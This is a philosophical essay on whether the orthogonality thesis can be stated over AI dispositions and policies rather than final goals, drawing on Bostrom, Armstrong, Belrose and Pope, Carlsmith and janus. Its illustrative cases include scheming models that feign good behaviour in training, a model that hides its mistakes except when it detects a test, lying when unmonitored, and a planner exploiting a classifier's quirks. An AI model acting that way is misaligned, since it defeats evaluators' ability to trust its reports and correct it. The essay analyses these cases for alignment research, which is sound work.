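# The orthogonality thesis stated over policies and dispositions instead of utility functions

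## The original thesis and its assumption of final goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard wording in 2012, and writers on AI risk have since used it to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be benevolent simply because it was intelligent. The thesis assumes that the system in question has a final goal. Most current AI systems are trained without anyone writing a goal into them, and researchers disagree about whether such systems have final goals at all. If a system has none, it is unclear whether the thesis applies to it.

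### Bostrom's wording and its logical form

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It does not include good judgement about which ends are worth having. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. If someone takes a night job to pay for a stamp collection, the job is an instrumental goal and the collection may be a final one. Bostrom deliberately chose odd examples of final goals, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely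 and maximising the number of paperclips.

Discussions of the thesis also use three technical terms that are easy to confuse. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how an agent ranks them, for instance 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every history of observations and actions. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heater on with probability 1 whenever the last reading was below 19 degrees, a rule that doesn't refer to outcomes or rank them. A reward is a number that a training procedure computes from a system's behaviour and uses to adjust the system, such as one point for each coin collected in a video game. The trained system may then pursue coins, points, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

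Write $I(x)$ for the intelligence of an agent $x$ and $F(x)$ for its final goal. Leaving out the "more or less", the thesis is

$$\forall \ell \;\forall g \;\exists x \;\big[\, I(x)=\ell \;\wedge\; F(x)=g \,\big]$$

The orthogonality thesis is a possibility claim. It states that for each pair of an intelligence level $\ell$ and a goal $g$, at least one possible agent has both. A highly intelligent paperclip maker would establish its pair even if it were never built, and the existence of many intelligent, kind machines would not refute the thesis. A critic has to find pairs that no possible agent could have. Bostrom allows for a few. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

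In the formula, $F(x)$ has a value only if $x$ has a final goal, so a system without one is neither an instance of the thesis nor a counterexample to it. Bostrom comes close to this case when he imagines a cognitive system so alien that it contains no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, but he still requires that its builders could motivate it to pursue any given final goal. He also remarks that an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes, which is a fairly demanding condition.

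### What the thesis is for

People use the thesis to block an inference from intelligence to good conduct. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the current form: the fact that a trained system is very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, human welfare included. Bostrom's own conclusion is that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolent concern for others. (He deals separately with the objection that a fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and act on them.)

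The orthogonality thesis does not make bad conduct likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or a human-respecting one, would be easy in practice. He thinks a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a tendency claim, meaning a claim about how often or how easily a combination arises among systems that people actually build, and it needs its own support. The stronger worry that such a machine would be dangerous also needs separate support. For this, Bostrom uses instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and survival.

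### Armstrong: from any goal to a utility function

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the longest early case for the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not remain intelligent, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe cannot function. He sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For systems that people could actually build, he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little.

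Armstrong states the assumption about goals in a footnote: "We need to assume it has goals, of course." He also gives an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The test depends only on behaviour and is much easier to pass than Bostrom's condition about decision processes. It is arguably too easy, because a marble would pass it by rolling to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim.

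An earlier online draft of *General purpose intelligence* uses utility functions to argue that an intelligent agent could have any goal. With unlimited computing power, the draft argues, we can treat any goal as equivalent to maximising some utility function. Even a morality of strict rules fits, if the function assigns 1 when the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. More generally, we can regard any agent that makes a finite number of decisions as maximising a certain utility function. The draft then considers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. No computer could run AIXI, but in theory it maximises any given utility function as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant. Every goal can therefore be paired with a supremely capable agent, so the thesis looks trivially true in this extreme case.

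The published paper drops this step. It pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent is rewarded for bringing about the states that satisfy the goal, and AIXI maximizes that reward. It also makes a distinction that is important for trained systems. A *prescriptive* utility function is one that a programmer gives to the machine, while a *descriptive* one is a formal summary of preferences the agent already has. The thesis is trivial for prescriptive functions, because the programmer can replace one with another. The programmer can't do this with a descriptive function, because it isn't a separate component of the agent.

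Armstrong grants that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans are not built around utility functions, and he makes a different argument for them. Human motivations range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and if people can build human-level AI at all, they can presumably reproduce any motivation that some human has had. He adds that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train an efficient intelligence to follow G, and that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design such an intelligence. Those claims do seem hard to believe, but every step of the argument refers to "an intelligence with goal G", so it covers only systems that already have a goal.

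### The weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, there is a possible agent that optimises for it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection. If the agent's goal is to maximise $U$, a function that scores outcomes, then under the strong form the only difficulty in its thinking is finding policies that lead to high $U$-scores.

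Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those paid humans. The strong form would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and if that failure made it worse at thinking in general, but the weak form could still be true.

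In both forms, the thesis is about the whole design space, not every architecture in it. AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can only care about functions of its own sensory data, and it would be hard to modify it to care about diamonds in the outside world. Arbital does not count this as an objection, because the thesis requires only one suitable agent anywhere in the design space. That reasoning is valid, but it means the thesis can hold even if the kind of system people are building cannot have a goal like diamonds, or any final goal at all.

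One of the entry's arguments does not depend on goals. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and the claim that some mind has a property P has that many chances to be true. The entry notes that this works for any P. P could be a disposition, such as lying under pressure or flattering every user, with no mention of the mind's goals. But because the argument is so general, it cannot detect any conflict between P and high intelligence. If the two are logically incompatible, no mind has both, however many minds are possible.

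### Why the assumption came into doubt

Armstrong's easy case was a machine with a utility function that its programmer can replace. Engineers now build most advanced systems by gradient descent. They run a network with billions of numerical weights on examples, measure how far its output falls short of a training objective, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall, repeating this an enormous number of times. The objective is in the training code, but the finished product is a file of weights, and nobody can open that file, find a line that reads "be helpful" and change it to "make paperclips". Opinions differ on whether training might nonetheless have produced something that functions as a final goal.

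Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, supplied the terms for the dispute. They criticised an argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI, one that feigns good behaviour in training while pursuing some ulterior end. According to that argument, very many goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few would make it honestly well behaved. Their main objection is that one cannot infer probabilities from a count of possibilities. Belrose later called their discussion of goals "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who think that counting is legitimate when the things counted are explanatorily basic.

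They call the view that goals are basic in this way *goal realism*. On this view, an AI has something like a goal slot and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot, and its behaviour follows from the two. They hold the opposing view, *goal reductionism*, on which training gives the AI a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of sorting the resulting behaviour. For the reductionist, a goal may or may not summarise that behaviour compactly, and there is no further fact about what the system's goal really was.

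One of their arguments is that a network with a true goal slot would have to carry information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another, whereas a specialised network can leave that information out. This argument is stronger against a fully general slot than against one that accepts only a limited range of goals.

Belrose and Pope's hospital example is a stronger challenge to the realist because the system in it does have an explicit inner objective. A planner asks a language model for N possible operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that as N grows, the planner will find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having the staff clean the surgical room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail administrators or hack servers as a system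 with the goal of avoiding lawsuits might. So a system can search hard for whatever scores well on an internal objective without coherently pursuing what that objective was supposed to measure. The example shows that this can happen but gives little reason to think that it must, since much depends on how crude the classifier is.

They also argue that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change without changing what it would do in at least one possible scenario. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental than goals, while admitting that the argument isn't airtight. The argument seems weaker than they admit, because one thing can supervene on another and still explain it. The heights of the pins in a lock cannot change without changing which keys would open it, yet the pin heights explain why a key works, not the other way round.

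The best reply in defence of goals is that they can be more compact than lists of behaviours. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that one could describe a chess program with a giant table of behaviours, such as a bishop capture here and a castling move there, but "it's trying to win" makes similar predictions far more compactly. A reductionist can accept this, since it concerns only how observers describe the program. The reply is stronger when applied to the network itself. Training seems to favour compact solutions, because simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, and this is a leading explanation of why networks generalise when they could have memorised their examples. A system that must succeed at many varied tasks may be more compact if it represents an aim and works out the means than if it stores a heuristic for every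 situation. The tendency to generalise, on which Belrose and Pope base their optimism, would then produce goals as well. Nobody has proved this, and it is unclear whether current architectures favour such a solution.

Commenters also question the word "likely" in Belrose and Pope's claim that training only has to produce systems that behave well in all scenarios they are likely to encounter. One reply is that training can only ensure this for scenarios like those in training. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the same discussion, illustrates the problem. They trained a game-playing agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. The two tendencies produce the same behaviour until someone moves the coin. Moving it in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem,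 which gives the reductionists some support, although the fix required someone to think of varying the coin's position.

### Looking inside the networks

Recent work gives some evidence that networks can contain something goal-like. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no built-in planning component. The agent appears to form plans internally using a search it learned in training, even in levels with extra boxes or where its own character is missing.

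Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a language model as it wrote code for a list of small tasks. They found 122 attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, whose combined output encodes the next task. More than 90 per cent of the time, they could get a description of the task, such as checking for palindromes, from that output three tokens before the code for it began. When they copied the encoding into a program in a different language, the model carried out the same operation there in as many as 96 per cent of cases, as judged by a second model that gave credit for partial matches. This encoding is close to what *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) means by a goal: a representation that controls behaviour and steers it towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal.

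It is not a final goal, though. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and does what remains. A different prompt would have given it a different goal. An encoded goal also need not control the model's behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model navigating a grid represents where the goal is, but overwriting the model's internal activations did not reliably change its actions.

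Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese might have the goal of getting that cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. Its behaviour fits all three, and a researcher probing its brain would need to define the goal before looking for it. This is a problem for realists, who need there to be a fact about which goal the mouse has, and for anyone who wants to state the orthogonality thesis precisely, since the thesis requires some way to tell one final goal from another.

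The thesis can still be true if goal reductionism is right. "Final goal" would then be a label for patterns of behaviour that a goal summarises compactly, and the thesis would be a claim about which of those patterns can accompany high intelligence. It would not cover a system whose behaviour has no such summary, however capable or dangerous that system is. Including such systems would require replacing goals with something else on Bostrom's second axis.

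## What dispositions are and how the thesis can be stated over them

Dispositions are the obvious candidate for the second axis. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A wine glass is disposed to shatter if someone hits it, even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. In the same sense, a language model may be disposed to flatter anyone who shows it a bad poem, and an observer can say so without deciding whether the model wants approval or wants anything at all. A system's disposition profile is the set of all its dispositions, or a named part of that set, such as its honesty under pressure.

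In the dispositional version of the orthogonality thesis, a system at almost any level of capability could have almost any disposition profile. Bostrom's thesis, which is about final goals, is the utility version.

### Triggers and manifestations

Philosophers usually describe a disposition by its trigger and its manifestation. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, takes a template from David Lewis: something is disposed at a certain time to give a certain response to a certain stimulus. The simplest account of what this means is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine:

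$$x \text{ is disposed to } M \text{ when } C \iff \text{if } C \text{ were the case, } x \text{ would } M$$

For the flattering model, $C$ is a user showing it a bad poem and $M$ is praise.

Everyday words for dispositions rarely name a trigger. "Fragile" presumably covers breaking when struck, but it is less clear whether it covers breaking when twisted or shaken, or whether a collapsing house of cards has broken in the relevant way. Most metaphysicians think such words refer to *multi-track* dispositions, which have many pairs of trigger and manifestation. Honesty also seems to be multi-track, since it includes both telling the truth when a user asks a direct question and admitting that a piece of code was never run. Two models could both deserve to be called honest and still differ on many such pairs, so no one can check a claim that any capability level is compatible with dishonesty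 without a list of pairs.

### Masks, mimics and finks

The simple conditional analysis gives the wrong answer in several kinds of case, and each has a counterpart in AI.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, though it would not break if someone hit the parcel. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that is disposed to kill whoever swallows it but won't kill a person who takes the antidote in time. Suppose a model would write instructions for making a nerve agent for anyone who asked, but the company running it filters out such answers before they reach the user. The model is still disposed to write the instructions, as anyone who ran a stolen copy without the filter would discover.

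A *mimic* is the reverse, where the behaviour appears without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when tapped, but a man who hates styrofoam will come and tear it apart if he hears a tap. The AI counterpart is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it reports its own mistakes whenever the task looks artificial, and hides them otherwise. Its evaluators see candid reports and credit it with a general disposition to report mistakes, which it does not have. One can also say that the model has a tendency to conceal its mistakes, and that the signs of a test mask this tendency.

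A *fink* changes a disposition at the moment of the trigger. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct if a conductor touched it. Similarly, a chat service might hand any conversation about weapons to a second, more cautious model. The service would then refuse dangerous requests, even though the first model might have complied with them all.

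That example raises the question of what counts as the "system". Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties, so two identical glasses are equally fragile wherever they are. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say the packed glass is disposed to break when someone hits it *without the packing*, not simply when someone hits it. The orthogonality thesis can be stated about a model with a filter attached or about the model alone, and these are different claims. The dispositional version is fairly easy to defend for whole services, because a company can add almost any refusal rule to a capable model. The claim about the model alone is more interesting, because it concerns which dispositions are compatible with the capability itself.

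Test recognition is harder to classify than a filter because it happens inside the model. Choi considers an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass, but also an inner property that would destroy that microstructure if anything struck the object. He holds that this object is not fragile, and several other philosophers disagree. By analogy, Choi could say that the test-recognising model has no disposition to hide its mistakes during tests, while his opponents could say that it has one, which test recognition suppresses. A more specific trigger avoids the dispute, because both sides can accept that the model is disposed to report mistakes when the task looks like a test and to hide them when it does not.

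A vaguer remedy is to say that a disposition shows itself only under normal conditions. But if "normal" has no independent definition, "the glass would break under normal conditions" means only that it would break except when it wouldn't. A developer who calls a model honest under normal conditions has the same problem unless they can say in advance which conditions those are.

### Dispositions that come in degrees

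Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a lie on one run and the truth on the next. This means there is often no single thing the model would do.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account that copes with this better. On their view, something is disposed to $M$ in $C$ if it would $M$ in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which $C$ holds. This also makes sense of comparisons, since one glass can break in more of those situations than another. Their idea adapts naturally to a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(M\mid h)$ is the probability of $M$ after a history $h$. If each history that contains the trigger has a weight $w(h)$, and the weights add up to 1, the strength of the disposition is

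$$r_\pi(M,C)=\sum_{h\in C} w(h)\,\pi(M\mid h)$$

Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 40 per cent of ordinary tasks and in none that it recognises as tests. If evaluators use only recognisable tests, they will measure a strength of 0 for this disposition. If one task in ten looks like a test to the model once it is in use, the strength there is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The model is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the two kinds of task are given different weights.

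The choice of weights is also the main difficulty with the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a principled way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of situations, or to say how much each situation should count. The problem is a little easier for AI developers, who face only finitely many prompts of a given length and can take the weights from actual use. But weights taken from use are close to zero for rare situations, such as a request to help with a coup, and those situations may matter most.

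### How a disposition differs from a record, a policy and a goal

A system's dispositions concern what it would do, not just what it has done. *Dispositions and Occurrences* quotes Ryle's remark that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered". A record of past behaviour is evidence about a disposition, but it can fit several dispositions equally well. Langosco's game-playing agent reliably collected a coin until the coin was moved, so its earlier record fit both a disposition to collect the coin and a disposition to go to the coin's usual location.

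A policy is closer to a disposition profile. It gives probabilities for the system's outputs after every possible history, including histories that never occur, so it determines every disposition whose trigger is in the system's input and whose manifestation is in its output. A disposition profile does not determine a policy in turn. For example, an enormous number of policies are polite to rude users, and they may have little else in common. A profile is therefore a coarser description than a policy, but usually a more useful one, since nobody could write out the whole policy of a large language model.

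A policy cannot respond to a fact that leaves no trace in the history, and this limits which dispositions it can produce. If monitored and unmonitored conversations look exactly alike to a model, it cannot lie only in the unmonitored ones. "It lies when nobody is watching" is shorthand for saying that the model is disposed to lie in response to certain cues, and that those cues tend to appear when nobody is watching.

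Goals usually bring dispositions with them, but a disposition need not come from a goal. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He doesn't want to hear anything, doesn't want the radios to be on, and sees no point in what he does. A model that ends every answer with a question, whether or not one is useful, might be like this. It is also hard to infer a goal from a single disposition, because what someone with a goal will do depends on their beliefs. A person who wants tea will go to the kitchen only if they think there is tea in it. (Whether one can always redescribe a policy as the pursuit of some goal is a separate, mathematical question.)

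Capability is what a system can achieve, as distinct from what it tends to do. Schwitzgebel, following Ryle, makes the same distinction for people: a husband may have the capacity to spend time smoothing over tensions in his marriage without any tendency to do so. But philosophers often use "disposition" broadly enough to include abilities. A system's full set of dispositions would then include its capabilities, and the two axes of the thesis would overlap. The profiles in the dispositional version therefore have to leave capabilities out, and it is not obvious that anyone can cleanly separate capabilities from other dispositions.

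### Carlsmith's definition of alignment

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk uses dispositions in a safety argument. Carlsmith calls an AI system fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if it would not seek power in ways its designers did not intend on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. A system is practically aligned in this respect if it would not do so on any input it will actually receive.

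Full and practical alignment both concern what a system would do across a set of inputs, and they differ only in the size of the set. A model that would seize control of a data centre if it read a particular sentence is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if nobody ever sends it that sentence. Practical alignment therefore depends partly on the model's surroundings.

Carlsmith's definition of misalignment still relies partly on goals. He counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it results from a problem with the system's objectives. This excludes incompetence, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it failed to see a lorry. A purely dispositional definition would need another way to separate misalignment from incompetence. One possible test is whether the system would still do the harmful thing if it had accurate information about the result. The car would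 presumably have braked if it had seen the lorry.

### If wanting is a way of being disposed

Some philosophers think that wanting something just is having certain dispositions. If so, the versions of the thesis about goals and about dispositions are closer than they seem. Ryle developed this kind of view in 1949, and Eric Schwitzgebel is a prominent current defender. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel holds that having an attitude, such as a belief, hope or desire, is mainly a matter of having dispositions that fit the ordinary stereotype of that attitude closely enough. He compares attitudes to personality traits such as extraversion, which seems to be nothing more than a tendency to enjoy parties, make friends easily and so on.

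In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel applies the idea to a father who wants his daughter to do well at school. The father is disposed to encourage her (a behavioural disposition), to feel disappointed when she fails (a phenomenal disposition, meaning one that involves conscious experience), and to make plans that help her (a cognitive disposition). These dispositions hold only other things being equal. For example, he won't urge her to do her homework while the house is on fire. Schwitzgebel holds that once the father has enough of these dispositions, there is no further question about whether he really has the desire.

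On Schwitzgebel's account of attitudes, brain structure and software matter only because they support dispositions. He imagines aliens who gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleased when they get it, and daydream about taking it home. People would naturally say that these aliens value molybdenum more than gold, even if they knew nothing about the aliens' biology. Schwitzgebel calls such accounts *superficial*, and contrasts them with *deep* accounts, which identify an attitude with some underlying state, such as a stored representation. In these terms, the goal realism that Belrose and Pope attacked is a deep account of goals, and their own reductionism is close to a superficial one.

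If Schwitzgebel is right, having a final goal means having a certain kind of disposition profile. The difference between final and instrumental goals also looks dispositional. We can test whether the stamp collector's night job is only a means by asking whether he would keep it if the stamps were free. On this view, the utility version of the thesis is the part of the dispositional version that covers goal-like profiles, so establishing the dispositional version would also establish the utility version.

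The dispositional version would still cover more systems, including those that fit no goal and those that partly fit several. Schwitzgebel's example of a partial fit is a dieter who reaches for the chocolate cake, looks away, and sincerely tells himself not to eat it. It is not quite right either to say or to deny that he wants to eat it. Bostrom's thesis assigns each agent a definite final goal, so it does not obviously apply to him.

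On a deep account, by contrast, the dispositional version could be true while the utility version is false. A system might be disposed to make paperclips in every situation where a paperclip maximiser would, yet lack the inner state that makes something a goal. This would matter to a philosopher of mind, but hardly to the people affected by what the system does.

Dispositionalism about desire is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon object that judging an action to be good can also dispose someone to do it, so a disposition to act cannot be what distinguishes a desire from such a judgement. Quinn's radio man seems to have the disposition without the desire. *Whimsical Desires* defends the possibility of desires that involve no disposition to act, because no action could help to satisfy them. Wishing that one had met a great-grandmother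 might be an example. Conflicting desires also seem to be a problem for dispositionalism, although *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell 2009) argues that a single thing can have conflicting dispositions.

Schwitzgebel can answer several of these objections by pointing to feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour. The radio man takes no pleasure in the radios and makes no plans for them, so he is a poor fit for the stereotype of wanting them on. The person who wishes they had met their great-grandmother can't act on the wish, but feels a pang on seeing her photograph. Ryle could perhaps have given the same answer, since *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens 2014) argues that he was never a behaviourist.

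These answers are less helpful for machines. If an AI system has no experiences, it has no phenomenal dispositions, and only its cognitive dispositions could distinguish a real desire from a radio-man compulsion. A policy does not include cognitive dispositions either, except where they affect the output. So a dispositionalist can consistently say that two systems with the same policy want different things. The two versions of the thesis are nearly the same only if the profiles include internal dispositions as well as behaviour.

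### Five formulations

The orthogonality thesis has no canonical statement for dispositions. The table lists five possible versions. $K(x)$ is the capability of a system $x$, and $D(x)$ is its disposition profile.

| | Claim | In symbols | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | For every computable policy, some possible system runs it | $\forall \pi\,\exists x\,[x \text{ runs } \pi]$ | Possibility | Follows from the meaning of "computable" |
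| (b) | For every capability level and every disposition profile, some possible system has both | $\forall \ell\,\forall d\,\exists x\,[K(x)=\ell \wedge D(x)=d]$ | Possibility | Reconstruction, replacing the goal in Bostrom's thesis with a profile |
| (c) | A predictor can simulate agents with any objective, at any competence up to its own | $\forall m\,\forall g\,\forall k\le K(m)\,\exists h\,[m \text{ given } h \text{ simulates an agent with } g \text{ and } k]$ | Possibility | janus, 2022; the symbols are a reconstruction |
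| (d) | Among systems that people build, capability carries no information about disposition | $P(D=d \mid K=\ell)=P(D=d)$ for all $\ell, d$ | Tendency | A common reading of the word "orthogonal" |
| (e) | Training can install any profile at any capability level at little extra cost | $\text{cost}(\ell,d)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\text{cost}(\ell)$ for all $\ell, d$ and some small $\varepsilon$ | Tendency | Reconstruction |

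Claim (a) is trivial. A policy is computable if some program computes it, and a large enough computer running that program is a possible system. The claim is not about capability, so it cannot show that capability and disposition vary freely. It does reduce the question to one about policies, since a highly capable and thoroughly dishonest machine is possible if and only if some computable policy is both highly capable and thoroughly dishonest.

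Claim (b) is the dispositional version itself, but it omits the word "almost". It needs that qualifier because some profiles, such as never producing any output, plainly conflict with high capability. It is much less obvious whether all the exceptions are as trivial as that one.

### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Claim (c) is the only one of the five with an established name. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed it in 2022, arguing that the language models of the time did not fit the usual picture of an agent with a goal. Developers had trained those models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of human text. If a user runs such a model repeatedly and adds each predicted token to the prompt, it can write a villain's lines and then those of the detective who catches him. The model does not seem to share either character's goals. Janus calls the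 model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. The relation is like that between the laws of physics and the people whose bodies obey them.

The prediction orthogonality thesis is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents who pursue any objective with any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power. janus derives it from the classical orthogonality thesis and the assumption that agents are in principle predictable, so if an agent with a given combination of intelligence and goal is possible, a predictor can simulate it. There is no lower limit on skill, because a good predictor can also predict unskilled agents. A model that predicts chess games well should predict a beginner's blunders and reproduce them when it simulates the beginner.

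The derivation is sound for some possible predictor, but it gives weaker support to the claim about any given one. An agent can be predictable in principle even if a particular model, trained on particular data, can't predict it, or if no prompt would make the model attempt the prediction. The formula in the table covers every $m$, so it is the strongest reading of the claim and probably too strong for models that anyone has trained.

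Thesis (c) orders its quantifiers differently from Bostrom's. Bostrom's thesis requires a separate possible agent for each pair of intelligence and goal, whereas in (c) a single model covers all the pairs within its power and the prompt selects one. The model has many narrow dispositions, and a different kind of prompt triggers each one, so it may not make much sense to ask whether the model as a whole is benevolent.

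As janus worded it, the thesis is still about agents with objectives, but another of janus's points extends it to other dispositions. Developers can train a predictor on any behaviour they have enough examples of, and the examples need not come from a utility maximiser. They could show people who contradict themselves, act at random, or are *corrigible*, meaning that they let others correct them or switch them off. It is hard to write down a utility function that makes an agent corrigible, but a developer with examples of corrigible behaviour can train a model to predict them. If that works at high levels of capability, it supports (b) for a range of profiles that the utility version handles badly.

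Critics accept that developers train these models on prediction but doubt that the result must be a simulator. A simulator in janus's sense steps forward through the process that produced the text, and many predictions cannot work like that. Someone who writes a crossword starts from the answer and composes the clue, but the page prints the clue first. A model that predicts the answer has to solve the clue, which the author never did. Critics also think that janus gives the prediction objective too much credit. In their view, much of what is distinctive about these models comes from the fact that training scores them one token at a time. If prediction required long chains of internal reasoning before each score, they would expect training to produce general problem-solving of a more goal-directed kind. (Others reply that ordinary training is less short-sighted than this suggests, because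 each adjustment also affects how the model processes earlier parts of the text.)

The objection counts more against the word "simulator" than against the thesis, because a model that solves the clue by its own method can still write convincing dialogue for a fool. The objection does weaken the idea that nothing lies behind the characters, since a model with its own problem-solving methods could have dispositions that no prompt selected. Developers also now train most deployed models further by rewarding particular kinds of behaviour, and (c) does not cover what that training adds.

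### Possibility and tendency

Claims (a), (b) and (c), like Bostrom's thesis, are about possible systems. Claims (d) and (e) depend on what happens when people build systems, so thought experiments cannot settle them.

(b) does not imply (d), although the name of the thesis encourages that inference. In statistics, "orthogonal" commonly means "uncorrelated", so people who hear that intelligence and goals are orthogonal may conclude that a system's intelligence provides no evidence about its goals. But suppose that companies train their most capable models hardest to refuse dangerous requests, and that hobbyists don't train their small models to refuse them. Capability would then be good evidence of a disposition to refuse, and (d) would be false. A highly capable model that refuses nothing would still be possible, so this would be no objection to (b).

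Claim (d) does not imply (b) either. If every system built so far were polite, capability would carry no information about politeness, but it would remain an open question whether a brilliant, rude machine was possible. Claim (d) also has no definite truth value until someone specifies a population. It might be false for the set of all models ever trained but roughly true for this year's ten most capable.

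Claim (e) concerns the cost of training a system with a given combination of capability and profile, where $\text{cost}(\ell)$ is the lowest cost of reaching capability $\ell$ with any profile. For the levels that people can reach, (e) is stronger than (b), because a combination that training can produce at low cost must be possible. But (e) does not imply (d). Even if every profile cost the same, developers could all choose the same one for their best models, and capability would then predict disposition. If (e) is true, it helps developers who want a capable and ruthless system as much as those who want a capable and honest one.

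## How policies and utility functions convert into each other

The dispositional version seems wider than the utility version because it covers systems that have no final goal. How much wider it is depends on what counts as a goal. If every utility function counts, then every system has a goal and the two versions cover the same systems.

### Every policy maximises something

Take a deterministic policy $\pi$, meaning one that picks a single action after each history and leaves nothing to chance. Score a whole history $h$, from the first observation to the last action, in the way that Armstrong's draft scored a morality of strict rules:

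$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes at that point}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A system that follows $\pi$ always scores 1, the highest possible score, so $\pi$ maximises expected $U_\pi$ in every environment.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction of this kind in 2018 to argue against the idea that intelligence alone gives a system goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument this way: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function cannot be enough to make a system goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. If it breaks down after an hour, it still scores 1, because it never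 made a wrong move.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses nearly the same function to make a more hopeful point, that a reward function can produce the behavior users intend. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its users intend. If $H$ isn't empty, some reward function makes the agent's best policy stay inside it. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. The paper calls this example trivial and adds that a learned reward model might be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

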